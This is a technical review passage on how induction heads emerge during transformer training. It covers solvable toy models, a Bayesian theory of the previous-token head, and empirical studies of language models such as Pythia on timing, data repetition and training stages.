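Muşat and colleagues confirmed the scaling by training the three-parameter model with different numbers of pairs. For α and β they used a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5 to separate the two curves more clearly. These runs kept the theorem's perpendicular vectors and fixed query, so they test the calculation but not its assumptions. The evidence that the other 16 parameters don't matter comes from separate experiments with random vectors, and nobody has proved how long learning takes in the network with all 19.

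### A fixed rule before an in-context rule

In the three-parameter model, the network waits with almost nothing learned. Language models have usually learned a great deal by the time induction heads form, including global bigrams. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, study a network that has to learn a fixed rule and an in-context rule together. (This is a different group from Wang and Sato.)

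Each token is a single random number from a normal distribution, and the network outputs two numbers. The first should equal the token two places before the last one, which makes the fixed rule a simple 4-gram. The second should equal a weighted average of earlier tokens, in which the weight of token x_s is proportional to

exp(w\*² × x_L × x_(s−1))

where x_L is the last token. A token thus counts for more if its predecessor is similar to the last token, as in an induction head with finite attention scores. A number r sets the importance of the 4-gram relative to the in-context rule. Wang and colleagues chose a 4-gram because a network with a previous-token head can already see the last two tokens, which would make a fixed rule based on either of them trivial.

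The model has six trainable numbers. One sets how quickly layer 1's attention falls off with distance. In layer 2, a positional head has a fall-off rate and an output weight for the 4-gram, and a content head has a query weight, a key weight and an output weight for the in-context rule. Layer 1 trains first, until it attends only to the previous token, and then layer 2 trains. The query and key weights start and stay equal, so a single number w can represent both.

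All weights start at a small value σ. For long sequences, Wang and colleagues prove that layer 2 learns in four phases:

1. Within a time that doesn't depend on sequence length, the 4-gram part of the loss falls to 1% of its initial value or less, while at least 99% of the in-context part remains.
2. The in-context part stays on a plateau.
3. The in-context part falls to 1% of its plateau value.
4. Both parts approach zero.

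For a sequence of L tokens, the length of the plateau is proportional to

(1 + r)² × L × ln(1/σ) / w\*²

Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau twice as long. Reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 has the same effect, because its logarithm doubles. Raising r from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

The formula combines two causes of delay. First, the score multiplies separate query and key weights, so while w is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Exponential growth from σ to a fixed size takes a time proportional to ln(1/σ), which explains the logarithm. The positional head does not have this delay because its fall-off rate enters its score directly. Second, the in-context part produces a small gradient because it makes up only about 1/[(1 + r)² L] of the initial loss.

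Exponential growth also explains why the end of the plateau looks abrupt. The weight w takes as long to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1, but only the second increase changes the predictions much. The theorem shows that the times until the in-context loss has fallen by 1% and by 99% are both proportional to the expression above. This doesn't quite prove that the drop is abrupt, because the theorem doesn't show that the gap between those times is comparatively short.

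The waiting time grows with L in the model of Wang and colleagues but with N² in that of Muşat and colleagues, most likely because Wang and colleagues train layer 1 first. If α is set to a very large value in the equations of Muşat and colleagues, which is equivalent to supplying a finished previous-token head, the initial growth rate of β also rises from order 1/N² to order 1/N. But their model has no factor of ln(1/σ), because it merges the query and key matrices and can start from exactly zero. Each model therefore leaves out one source of delay that an ordinary transformer has.

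Training layer by layer also means that the previous-token head is already complete when the plateau in the theorem begins. The theorem can explain why a network learns a fixed rule before it learns to match content, but not when the previous-token head forms.

Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with tokens of +1 and −1, which gave nearly the same curves as normally distributed tokens. With 100-dimensional tokens, plain gradient descent was still on the plateau after 50,000 steps, while Adam left it after several smaller plateaus. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with both layers learning together. The positional parameters grew first. The query and key matrices grew slowly and then roughly exponentially, and the loss left a plateau as they did so. This fits the first cause, but Wang and colleagues measured only the overall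 size of the parameters, so we can't tell whether an induction head formed at that point.

### How memorized pairs slow the induction head

In Wang and colleagues' setup, the fixed rule and the in-context rule apply to separate outputs, so learning one never removes the need to learn the other. In language, however, a memorized association and an earlier passage often predict the same next word. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping group, extends the symmetry argument to this situation.

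They consider sequences made of short blocks of tokens with random gaps between them. This format covers the item-label task, in-context n-grams and tasks that chain several look-ups together. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, like "Alan" and "Turing", which a network can store in its weights. Rare tokens get new vectors in every sequence, so a network can't memorize anything about them.

Exchanging one fixed pair for another leaves the data distribution unchanged, and so does shifting all positions by the same amount. With blocks of two tokens, these symmetries leave four comparisons in layer 1: a token with itself, a token with its partner, a position with itself, and a position with the one before it. As in the earlier proof, layer 2 has four times as many, or 16. The output has 8, because it can read a token or its partner from any of four places. A two-layer network with one head per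 layer therefore has 28 directions instead of 19.

Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start as a combination of these 28 directions, they remain one when trained on the average gradient. They call the set of such combinations an invariant manifold. They do not prove that weights starting elsewhere, such as randomly initialized weights, move toward this manifold. In one experiment the weights did become more aligned with the 28 directions during training, but the experiment used a simplified network whose fixed value and output matrices write into separate subspaces.

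They also argue that the result extends to networks with MLPs, but this argument is less convincing. It requires that transforming the data and applying the MLP's nonlinear function to each coordinate give the same result in either order. This is true if the transformation only reorders the coordinates, but shifting positions rotates them, and with a rotation the order generally matters.

In the two-layer network, four directions grew much more than the rest. Three were α, β and γ again. The fourth, δ, predicts the current token's usual partner without using attention at all. To test what they do, Musat and colleagues removed everything else from a trained network:

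| Directions kept | Accuracy when only the sequence helps | Accuracy when only memory helps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Any two of α, β, γ | At most 0.05 | At most 0.06 |

Removing any of the first three destroys in-context learning, which is good evidence that they form one circuit. The network had also memorized nearly all the pairs, but the induction head mostly overrode this memorization when both were active.

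In their experiments, δ levelled off before the other three had grown much. Musat and colleagues then calculate what this does to the gradient of the induction head. Let f_r be the share of queries that are rare tokens, and f_v the share of common queries whose partner in the sequence is not the usual one, as when "Baker" follows "Alan". There are three cases:

- If the query is rare, memory contributes nothing, and the gradient is unchanged.
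- If the query is common but has an unusual partner, memory confidently predicts the wrong token. The right answer had a probability close to zero before and still does, so the gradient is again almost unchanged.
- If the query is common and has its usual partner, memory already predicts the right answer, and almost no gradient remains.

Only the first two cases still train the induction head, so its average gradient shrinks by the factor

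f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

With both shares at 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Once the network had memorized the pairs, the induction head would take about five times as long to form, if nothing else changed. If both shares were zero, no gradient would remain and the head would never form.

The formula gives a more exact version of Nguyen and Reddy's account of how memorization slows in-context learning. It also fits the effects Chan and colleagues found when they added classes or varied the labels.

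The factor is exact only in the limit where the memorized predictions are certain and the vocabulary is very large. The theorem also assumes that the query's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the sequence by chance. Musat and colleagues estimate that the error from such coincidences is proportional to the number of blocks times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of common tokens. Their networks had 4 blocks and 16 common tokens. If 90% of tokens were common, this would give 4 × 0.9 / 16, or about 0.2, which is as large as the factor of 0.19. In the run behind the table above, only 10% of tokens were common, so the error was much smaller, but memorization also had much less effect. The formula is therefore more reliable for large vocabularies than for the small ones in the experiments.

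Because δ bypasses attention, memorization in this model can only hinder the induction head. The theorem leaves out shared parts like the second layer in Singh and colleagues' network, through which one strategy helped the other to form.

### Burstiness strengthens the signal

A second theorem concerns sequences in which the pair that answers the query appears b times among n blocks. If n is much larger than b, the gradient of the induction head is b times as large as when the pair appears once. Layer 2 initially spreads its attention over all the blocks. Each copy of the pair contributes the same useful signal, while the contributions of the other blocks average to zero. The extra copies hardly change how much attention each block gets, because the other blocks far outnumber them.

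The proof covers sequences of rare tokens, but Musat and colleagues note that the memorization factor simply multiplies the result. With three appearances and both shares at 0.1, the gradient would be 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 times its value with one appearance and no memorization.

The relative error is of order b/n, which is about 3% for 3 appearances among 100 blocks. In the bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues, it would be of order 3/8, so the theorem can't be expected to give the size of their result, though it explains the direction.

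In the 2025 paper, Muşat and colleagues suggested that burstiness might work by shortening the effective length of the context. Increasing burstiness isn't quite the same as shortening the context, though. Halving the number of pairs makes the gradient of β four times as large, because it strengthens both the trace that layer 1 copies and the attention that each label receives, whereas doubling b only doubles the number of useful labels.

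### Three possible circuits in three layers

A two-layer network has only one place for each head, but with three layers and one head in each, an induction circuit can use any two of the layers. Musat and colleagues trained such networks on sequences of rare tokens to find out which of the three circuits forms. All three need an α-type number for the previous-token head, a β-type number for matching and a γ-type number for the output, and some of these are shared:

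| Parameters | Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting values that favoured the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, β, γ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Large β and large β″ |
| α, β′, γ′ | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Larger β |
| α′, β″, γ′ | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Large β″ |

In each run, they drew the starting values of β and β″ at random between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner. They repeated this for several thousand pairs of starting values.

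Which circuit forms seems to depend on the initial values of parameters outside that circuit as well as its own. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when β″, one of its own parameters, started out large. A larger initial β seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3 form, although that circuit doesn't contain β. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to require both β and β″ to start out large, although it doesn't contain β″.

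Musat and colleagues suggest an explanation based on which layers the circuits share. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 both need α and do their matching in different layers, so they can grow together. This would explain the gradual boundary between their regions of starting values. The third circuit needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that layer to match content. The third circuit also competes with the circuit in layers 1 and 3 over what layer 3 should match. These conflicts would explain the sharp boundaries between the third circuit's region and the other two. A large β″ might therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the third circuit, which then holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The training curves of 12 runs appeared to fit this explanation, but Musat and colleagues did not test it by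 intervening on one circuit and measuring the others.

The experiment shows that small differences in starting weights can determine where an induction head forms, even when the data and the final task are identical. It doesn't show how often each circuit would form in an ordinary three-layer transformer. After every step, Musat and colleagues projected the weights back onto the seven numbers in the table, so no other mechanism could develop. They also always started β′ at zero, so the circuit in layers 1 and 3 couldn't begin with an advantage in matching, as the other two could.

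## A Bayesian theory of the previous-token head: transitions in the amount of data

Most of the theories so far assume unlimited data and address how long an induction head takes to form. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead ask which attention pattern the data favour when a network has only P training sequences but as much training time as it needs. They study only the previous-token head, which they call the copy head.

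### Posteriors, valleys and two kinds of transition

The theory starts with a Gaussian prior over the weights, centred on zero, so large weights are improbable before any data are seen. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the training labels given the weights gives the posterior. Many settings of the weights produce the same attention pattern, and Lavie and colleagues add up the posterior probabilities of those settings to get a posterior over attention patterns.

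One can picture the result as a landscape in which lower points correspond to more probable patterns. An order parameter, such as the amount of copying, is a number that describes a pattern's position in this landscape. As P grows, the landscape changes shape, and its lowest point, which is the most probable pattern, can move.

Suppose the height at an order parameter m is rm²/2 + m⁴/4, and r falls as data accumulate. While r is positive, the only valley is at m = 0. When r becomes negative, m = 0 becomes a hilltop between two valleys at ±√(−r). At r = −0.01, the valleys are at ±0.1, so m leaves zero without a jump, as in any second-order phase transition. Just before the transition, the valley floor is almost flat and m fluctuates widely, which can serve as a warning of the transition.

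In a first-order phase transition, two valleys coexist, and the lowest point jumps from the first to the second when the second becomes deeper, just as the density of water jumps when it boils. A crossover is a fast but smooth change with no such threshold.

Only infinitely large systems have perfectly sharp transitions. In this theory, a large factor multiplies the height and plays the role of system size. With the experiments' settings, the probability of a pattern is roughly proportional to e^(−375 × height), so the bottom of a valley that is 0.02 lower is about 1,800 times as probable.

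### Reducing the attention matrix to two numbers

Each training sequence has L tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from V possible ones. The label at each position is the previous token, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence. The network has one layer with one attention head and no causal mask. Lavie and colleagues score it by squared error.

With 25 tokens, the attention matrix has 625 entries. The task treats all positions alike, so Lavie and colleagues keep only two patterns, uniform pooling over all positions and copying from the previous one. Each position gives a weight of u/L to every position and an extra c/√L to the one before it, so the order parameters u and c measure the strength of pooling and copying. Pure pooling means u = 1 and c = 0, and pure copying means u = 0 and c = √L.

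The prior pulls both numbers towards zero. The data favour patterns from which the output matrix can recover the labels, and do so more strongly as P grows.

### Linear attention pools first and copies gradually

Lavie and colleagues first solve the model for linear attention, which has no softmax, so the attention weights don't have to be positive or sum to one. For L = 25 and V = 5, the theory gives two thresholds.

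With fewer than about 23 sequences, the only minimum is at u = c = 0, and the network ignores its input. At about 23 sequences, this point becomes unstable and u grows continuously, in a second-order transition to uniform pooling. Two equally deep minima now exist, with opposite signs of u, because the output matrix can reverse the sign. At about 322 sequences, copying also becomes favourable, and the lowest minimum moves smoothly from pooling to copying. This change is a crossover because the sign of u is already fixed, so there is no symmetry left to break.

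Lavie and colleagues report the first transition in their experiments at about P = 100, but it starts earlier. Their formula gives P = 23, and attention in the trained networks moves away from zero somewhere above P = 20. They tested 20, 60 and 100 sequences, and at 100 the networks were already pooling evenly.

They identify pooling with the unigram stage that Edelman and colleagues observed. The attention pattern is the same, but pooling has another use in this task, because a linear-attention network with u = c = 0 outputs zero and has to attend to something even to output the average label, 1/V for each token. In the formula for the first threshold, each sequence's token counts contribute only about 0.5% of the pull towards pooling, and the average label contributes the rest. The transition therefore resembles learning to guess uniformly at least as much as learning to count tokens.

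### Softmax attention jumps

A softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a network that has learned nothing already pools, and u is always 1 − c/√L. One number is then enough to describe the pattern. Let s be the amount by which the previous token's attention score exceeds all the others. Its weight is

w = e^s / (e^s + L − 1)

In a slightly simplified form, the height of the landscape is

s² − [P / (σ²L)] × (1 − 1/V) × w² / (q + σ²V/P)

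where q is the sum of the squared attention weights from one position and σ² is a rescaled noise level. The first term comes from the prior and the second from the data. The experiments correspond to σ² = 1.2, if both prior scales are 1, which reproduces the thresholds of 23 and 322. At P = 285 the formula gives:

| Score advantage s | Weight on previous token | Cost from the prior | Gain from the data | Height |
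|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| 1.1 | 11% | 1.21 | 1.42 | −0.21 |
| 1.7 | 19% | 2.89 | 3.15 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 46% | 9 | 6.55 | 2.45 |

The two minima, at s = 0.4 and s = 1.7, are equally deep, with a maximum between them. The penalty grows with the square of s. The weight grows almost exponentially at first, so the gain eventually catches up with the penalty, but the weight levels off once the previous token dominates. With more data, the minimum at s = 1.7 is deeper, and the most probable pattern jumps there.

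Lavie and colleagues report this first-order transition near P = 300, where the loss drops abruptly. By the formula above, the weight on the previous token rises from 6% to 19% at the transition and reaches only about 36% at P = 800, so the transition does not produce a sharp previous-token head. This agrees with the attention maps in the paper, where the copying pattern first appears at P = 300 and is sharper at P = 800.

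### How the thresholds grow

The thresholds grow at different rates with sequence length and vocabulary. The numbers below come from the full formulas, with V = 5 and the same noise level:

| Change | Growth of the required P | L = 25 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention starts to pool | V² | 23 | 28 |
| Linear attention crosses over to copying | L^(3/2) V^(1/2) | 322 | about 2,660 |
| Softmax attention jumps to copying | L ln² L | about 250 | about 1,850 |

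The last rate arises because the previous token needs a score advantage of about ln L to outweigh L − 1 other tokens. Under the prior, this advantage carries a penalty of ln² L. The gain is proportional to P/L, so P has to grow like L ln² L for the gain to match the penalty. The formula for the jump is an approximation for long sequences, which is why it gives 250 rather than 285 at L = 25.

Going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies the softmax rate, L ln² L, by 8.2 (from 259 to 2,121) and the linear rate, L^(3/2), by 8. So although Lavie and colleagues describe softmax as an improvement of order √(LV), the logarithms cancel most of this advantage at these lengths. The rate L ln² L also assumes a small vocabulary. If V is much larger than ln² L, their softmax threshold also depends on vocabulary size, growing like L√V ln L.

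All three thresholds are proportional to the noise level, so a figure such as 300 sequences, found in one experimental setting, can't be used as an estimate for other networks.

### Checks with trained networks

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks for each of 14 values of P, with vectors of 10,000 numbers. They used Adam and then Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with added noise that, if run long enough, visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. With both methods, the order parameters closely matched the predicted values. When they varied sequence length and vocabulary, the loss also changed roughly where the theory predicts.

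For softmax attention, the two patterns accounted for nearly all of the attention matrix. The same was true for linear attention trained with Adam, but the Langevin samples for linear attention partly used other patterns between 300 and 600 sequences. Lavie and colleagues attribute this to the large fluctuations they expect near the crossover.

The two methods aren't fully independent checks, because the Langevin runs started from the Adam solutions. All the softmax runs reached the better solution, but with linear attention some Adam runs ended in a worse local minimum, and Lavie and colleagues left these out. They selected runs by loss and not by agreement with the theory, which is reasonable for testing a claim about the most probable pattern. But the theory then doesn't predict how often ordinary training finds that pattern.

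The evidence for a true discontinuity comes mainly from the theory. Near the jump, the experiments used 250, 275, 300 and 400 sequences, and a finite set of values can't distinguish a jump from a very steep slope.

### Can the jump be foreseen?

Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition comes without warning, which would make the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". But with linear attention, fluctuations grow before the first transition, and the later crossover is gradual. If dangerous capabilities also appeared without warning, tests on networks trained with slightly less data might miss them.

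This conclusion is stronger than the theory supports. Their appendix says only that there need not be a smooth precursor, and their formula contains a small one. The most probable weight on the previous token is 4.2% at P = 100, 5.1% at P = 250 and almost 6% just before the jump. One could hardly guess the jump from this drift alone, but could predict the threshold in advance from the formula. The theory does support the claim that extrapolating the loss or the attention from smaller datasets would fail.

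Gopalani and Hu (2025) also found hidden progress during training. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, they trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. They knew which inputs the network should attend to for each output, so they could measure the share of attention on the right positions. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. The measure therefore tracks something that affects when the loss falls.

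Gopalani and Hu used linear attention in their main experiments, and Lavie and colleagues also expect gradual change in that case. But Gopalani and Hu report similar results with softmax attention, so the gradual rise doesn't depend on removing the softmax.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines public checkpoints of the Pythia language models. After 1.07 billion training tokens, the strongest previous-token score in the early layers was 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the induction score was still 0.019. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. This is good evidence that one could have anticipated the induction head from the previous-token score. It doesn't contradict Lavie and colleagues, because their claim is about the previous-token head, and this comparison doesn't show what preceded that head.

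Internal measurements don't always reveal a transition in advance. Singh and colleagues measured how much more the query attended to the correct label than to the wrong one, and this difference rose together with the phase change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that capabilities can appear sharply even when researchers track a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token. It also finds that intervening on a few attention heads can bring out a capability before it would appear naturally, so much of the mechanism behind it may already have formed. Predicting a jump seems to depend on measuring the right part of the model, which is easier when one already knows the circuit.

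### More data and more training are different things

Another difference is that Gopalani and Hu follow one network through training, whereas Lavie and colleagues compare separate networks, each trained to the end on a different number of sequences. A first-order transition in P means that the best solution changes abruptly between two datasets. The weights of any one network could still move gradually towards that solution.

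An abrupt drop during training also doesn't require a transition in P. The small models that Muşat and colleagues and Wang and colleagues solved have long plateaus even with unlimited data. Lavie and colleagues link their two stages to the training times of Muşat and colleagues, which grow with N and N², but the number of gradient steps and the number of different sequences are different quantities.

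Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared both kinds of transition in a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. The network's weight vectors tend to form regular polygons. In samples from the posterior, the preferred solution changed from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 training examples. During ordinary training, the network also moved abruptly between polygons, but the researchers never saw it make this change. They explain that two solutions may be too far apart, or have too high a barrier between them, for gradient descent to move from one to the other.

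They still suspect that most abrupt changes in training have a counterpart in the posterior, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If it is right, the theory of Lavie and colleagues could help explain the phase change in transformers. So far the evidence for it comes from a network without attention. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) finds that an attention layer attends by position when data are scarce and by content when they are plentiful, but this transition also occurs in the amount of data rather than during training.

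### From the copy task to an induction circuit

The calculation depends on several simplifications: very wide vectors, strong regularization, and an average over all possible sequences in place of the actual training set. The tokens are independent and equally common, unlike those in a Markov chain or a text. The model has no causal mask, so an untrained softmax head pools over later tokens as well as earlier ones.

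The most important simplification is probably that the copy task's labels directly train the network to retrieve the previous token at every position. In an induction circuit, that token helps only if layer 2 can use it, and in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, layer 1 learned its part last. Changes in layer 2 could alter the landscape for layer 1 while layer 1 is learning, which might make the jump gradual or steeper. Lavie and colleagues write down equations for several layers but don't solve them, and they name a two-layer transformer with a causal mask as the natural next step.

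## Observations of language models: what the small models explain

Olsson and colleagues found the phase change by following 34 language models through training. The smallest had a single layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Some had only attention layers, while others also had MLPs. To measure how much each model gained from extra context, they computed an in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts.

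In models with more than one layer, this gain was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window, and then stayed there. At a gain of 0.4, the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. The window ran from about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump where the loss briefly fell faster instead of continuing to level off. The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

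Unlike in the Markov-chain task, a language model's total loss has no long plateau before the bump, because the model is learning many other things at the same time. The in-context learning score is a closer counterpart to the plateau, since it is nearly flat before the window.

### Which of this evidence is causal

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to form. They replaced the key at each position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

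new key_j = σ(α) × key_j + (1 − σ(α)) × key_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a trainable number between 0 and 1, separate for each head. The mixture replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and two-layer models did so earlier. This agrees with the small models, where supplying the first layer's part of the circuit makes the improvement come sooner.

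"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports experiments that removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret there, since MLPs can interact with the heads and several heads can do the same job.

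Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots per run, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational. They point out that models may learn to combine layers in general during the phase-change window, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The learning rate is a smaller concern. In the small models it rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of their window, but one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

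Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also did more than copy. In lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one, and it also passed the random-token test for induction heads. The small models explain how a network learns to match identical tokens, but most of them can't explain how "June" comes to match "March", because they treat different tokens as unrelated.

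### When induction heads emerge in pretraining

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula for the timing. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences per batch (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C). They also used public checkpoints of six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To date the emergence, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the strongest prefix-matching score, and took the end of the first, flat segment. Across 35 models, the best fit was

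updates until emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads emerge by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. But each update processes twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by 55% and 30%, respectively. This may explain why earlier studies placed the emergence anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

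Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 on a logarithmic scale. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates. They also repeated six settings with three random seeds. The table compares the averages with the formula:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Updates observed | Updates by the formula |
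|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

The formula matches the overall trend but doesn't capture how the effects of context length and batch size level off. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates before onset by about 11%, where the formula predicts 35%. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, where the formula predicts 40%. The formula is also less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which processed about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192. It predicts an onset at roughly 400 million tokens for these models, but the observed window started at about a billion. Their contexts were longer than any used to fit the formula, and their slow learning-rate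 warm-up may have added to the delay.

Model size made no detectable difference to the number of updates needed. For a model ten times as large, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. This fits the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which the waiting time doesn't depend on the width of the vectors.

The effect of context length seems to contradict the theory. In the solvable models, the waiting time grows with the sequence length or even its square. But in the language models with 16 sequences per batch, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens cut the number of updates to about a sixth.

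One reason is that a longer text contains more repeated pairs, whereas in the solvable models a longer sequence usually adds distractors but no useful matches. Gradient noise is probably another reason. The theories use the population gradient, so batch size has no effect in them. In real training, each update uses a small sample, and longer sequences make that sample larger. The noise should stop mattering once the sample is large enough, and the levelling off in the table suggests that it does.

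The delay predicted by theory might appear in that range. With 128 sequences per batch, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the longest contexts made induction heads emerge later again. They don't know whether this reversal is systematic, but they suggest that the right earlier token is harder to find in longer sequences, as Zucchet and colleagues found in a synthetic recall task.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

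Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed to isolate the effect of repetition, and selected text so that the share of sequences containing a repeated pair varied from 30% to 100%. No induction head formed at 30%. Above that, more repetition made the score rise faster once it began to rise, but did not significantly change when the rise began.

The solvable models predict an earlier onset with more repetition. This test compares only a handful of settings, too few to reject the prediction, and the correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, in the predicted direction.

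A second experiment used sequences sampled from the bigram statistics of web text, with two adjustable quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by something that followed it before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of these four, only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

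Among 60 models, reliability mattered more than frequency. The fitted boundary, where the predicted final prefix-matching score is 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.37 to form at a frequency of 0.1, but only about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. At a reliability of 0.1, none formed at any frequency. In the solvable models, a weak signal only delays their formation, so some networks below the boundary might form induction heads with more training.

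The last experiment replaced the web-text statistics with artificial ones. When each token was drawn independently of the one before, apart from the imposed repetitions, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures showed partial induction behaviour. This is surprising, because induction heads form readily in the Markov-chain and item-label tasks, which have no global bigrams. The result also raises the possibility that learning global bigrams helps the induction head form, as the shared second layer did in the network of Singh and colleagues. In the model of Musat and colleagues, by contrast, memorized pairs can only slow its formation.

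### A sudden head from evenly spread data

A sudden change in a model could come from a sudden change in its data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, investigated which training samples produce induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. (This is a different group from those of Chen, Sheen and colleagues and of Chen, Bruna and Bietti.) They used influence functions, which estimate how much a measurement of a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. The estimate for a sample is

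−(gradient of its loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the measurement)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They restricted all three factors to the weights of a single head and measured how well that head performs induction.

The most influential tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues then retrained the models with some of them removed or duplicated. Removing at most 10% of the samples made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way.

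The influential samples were spread evenly over training, even though the heads appeared suddenly. This is expected because the Pythia data were shuffled before training. In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the head was forming, with influential samples from earlier or later steps. Samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 and 1,900–2,000 all worked clearly better than random ones. A sample's usefulness therefore depends on its content, and samples seen before the jump would have been just as useful during it.

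They also discarded the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose. This is much like using a batch one twentieth as large. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that the head needs about three times as many updates to form with a batch that small, so it should still form, but more slowly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the head appears. This fits the small models, in which constant data produce a sudden drop because the parts of the circuit strengthen each other. But the experiments don't show that the parts do this in Pythia. A single part growing exponentially from a small start could also look sudden.

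In these experiments, the in-context learning score changed together with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning, though they concede that hidden common causes remain possible. The evidence is weaker than removing the heads would provide, because repetitive data could also train other parts of the model that benefit from repetition.

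### Global statistics before in-context statistics

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed timeline for a small language model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters. It divides the model's training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without changing the loss. A new stage starts whenever the coefficient levels off.

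| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned global bigrams |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were close to the bigram frequencies of the whole training set. Hoogland and colleagues compare this progression with the one that Edelman and colleagues found in the Markov-chain task. However, a network trained on that task has only in-context statistics to learn, while the language model first learns bigram statistics that hold across all texts. Its progression is more like those in the tasks of Bietti and colleagues and of Musat and colleagues, where networks also learned the global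 regularities first.

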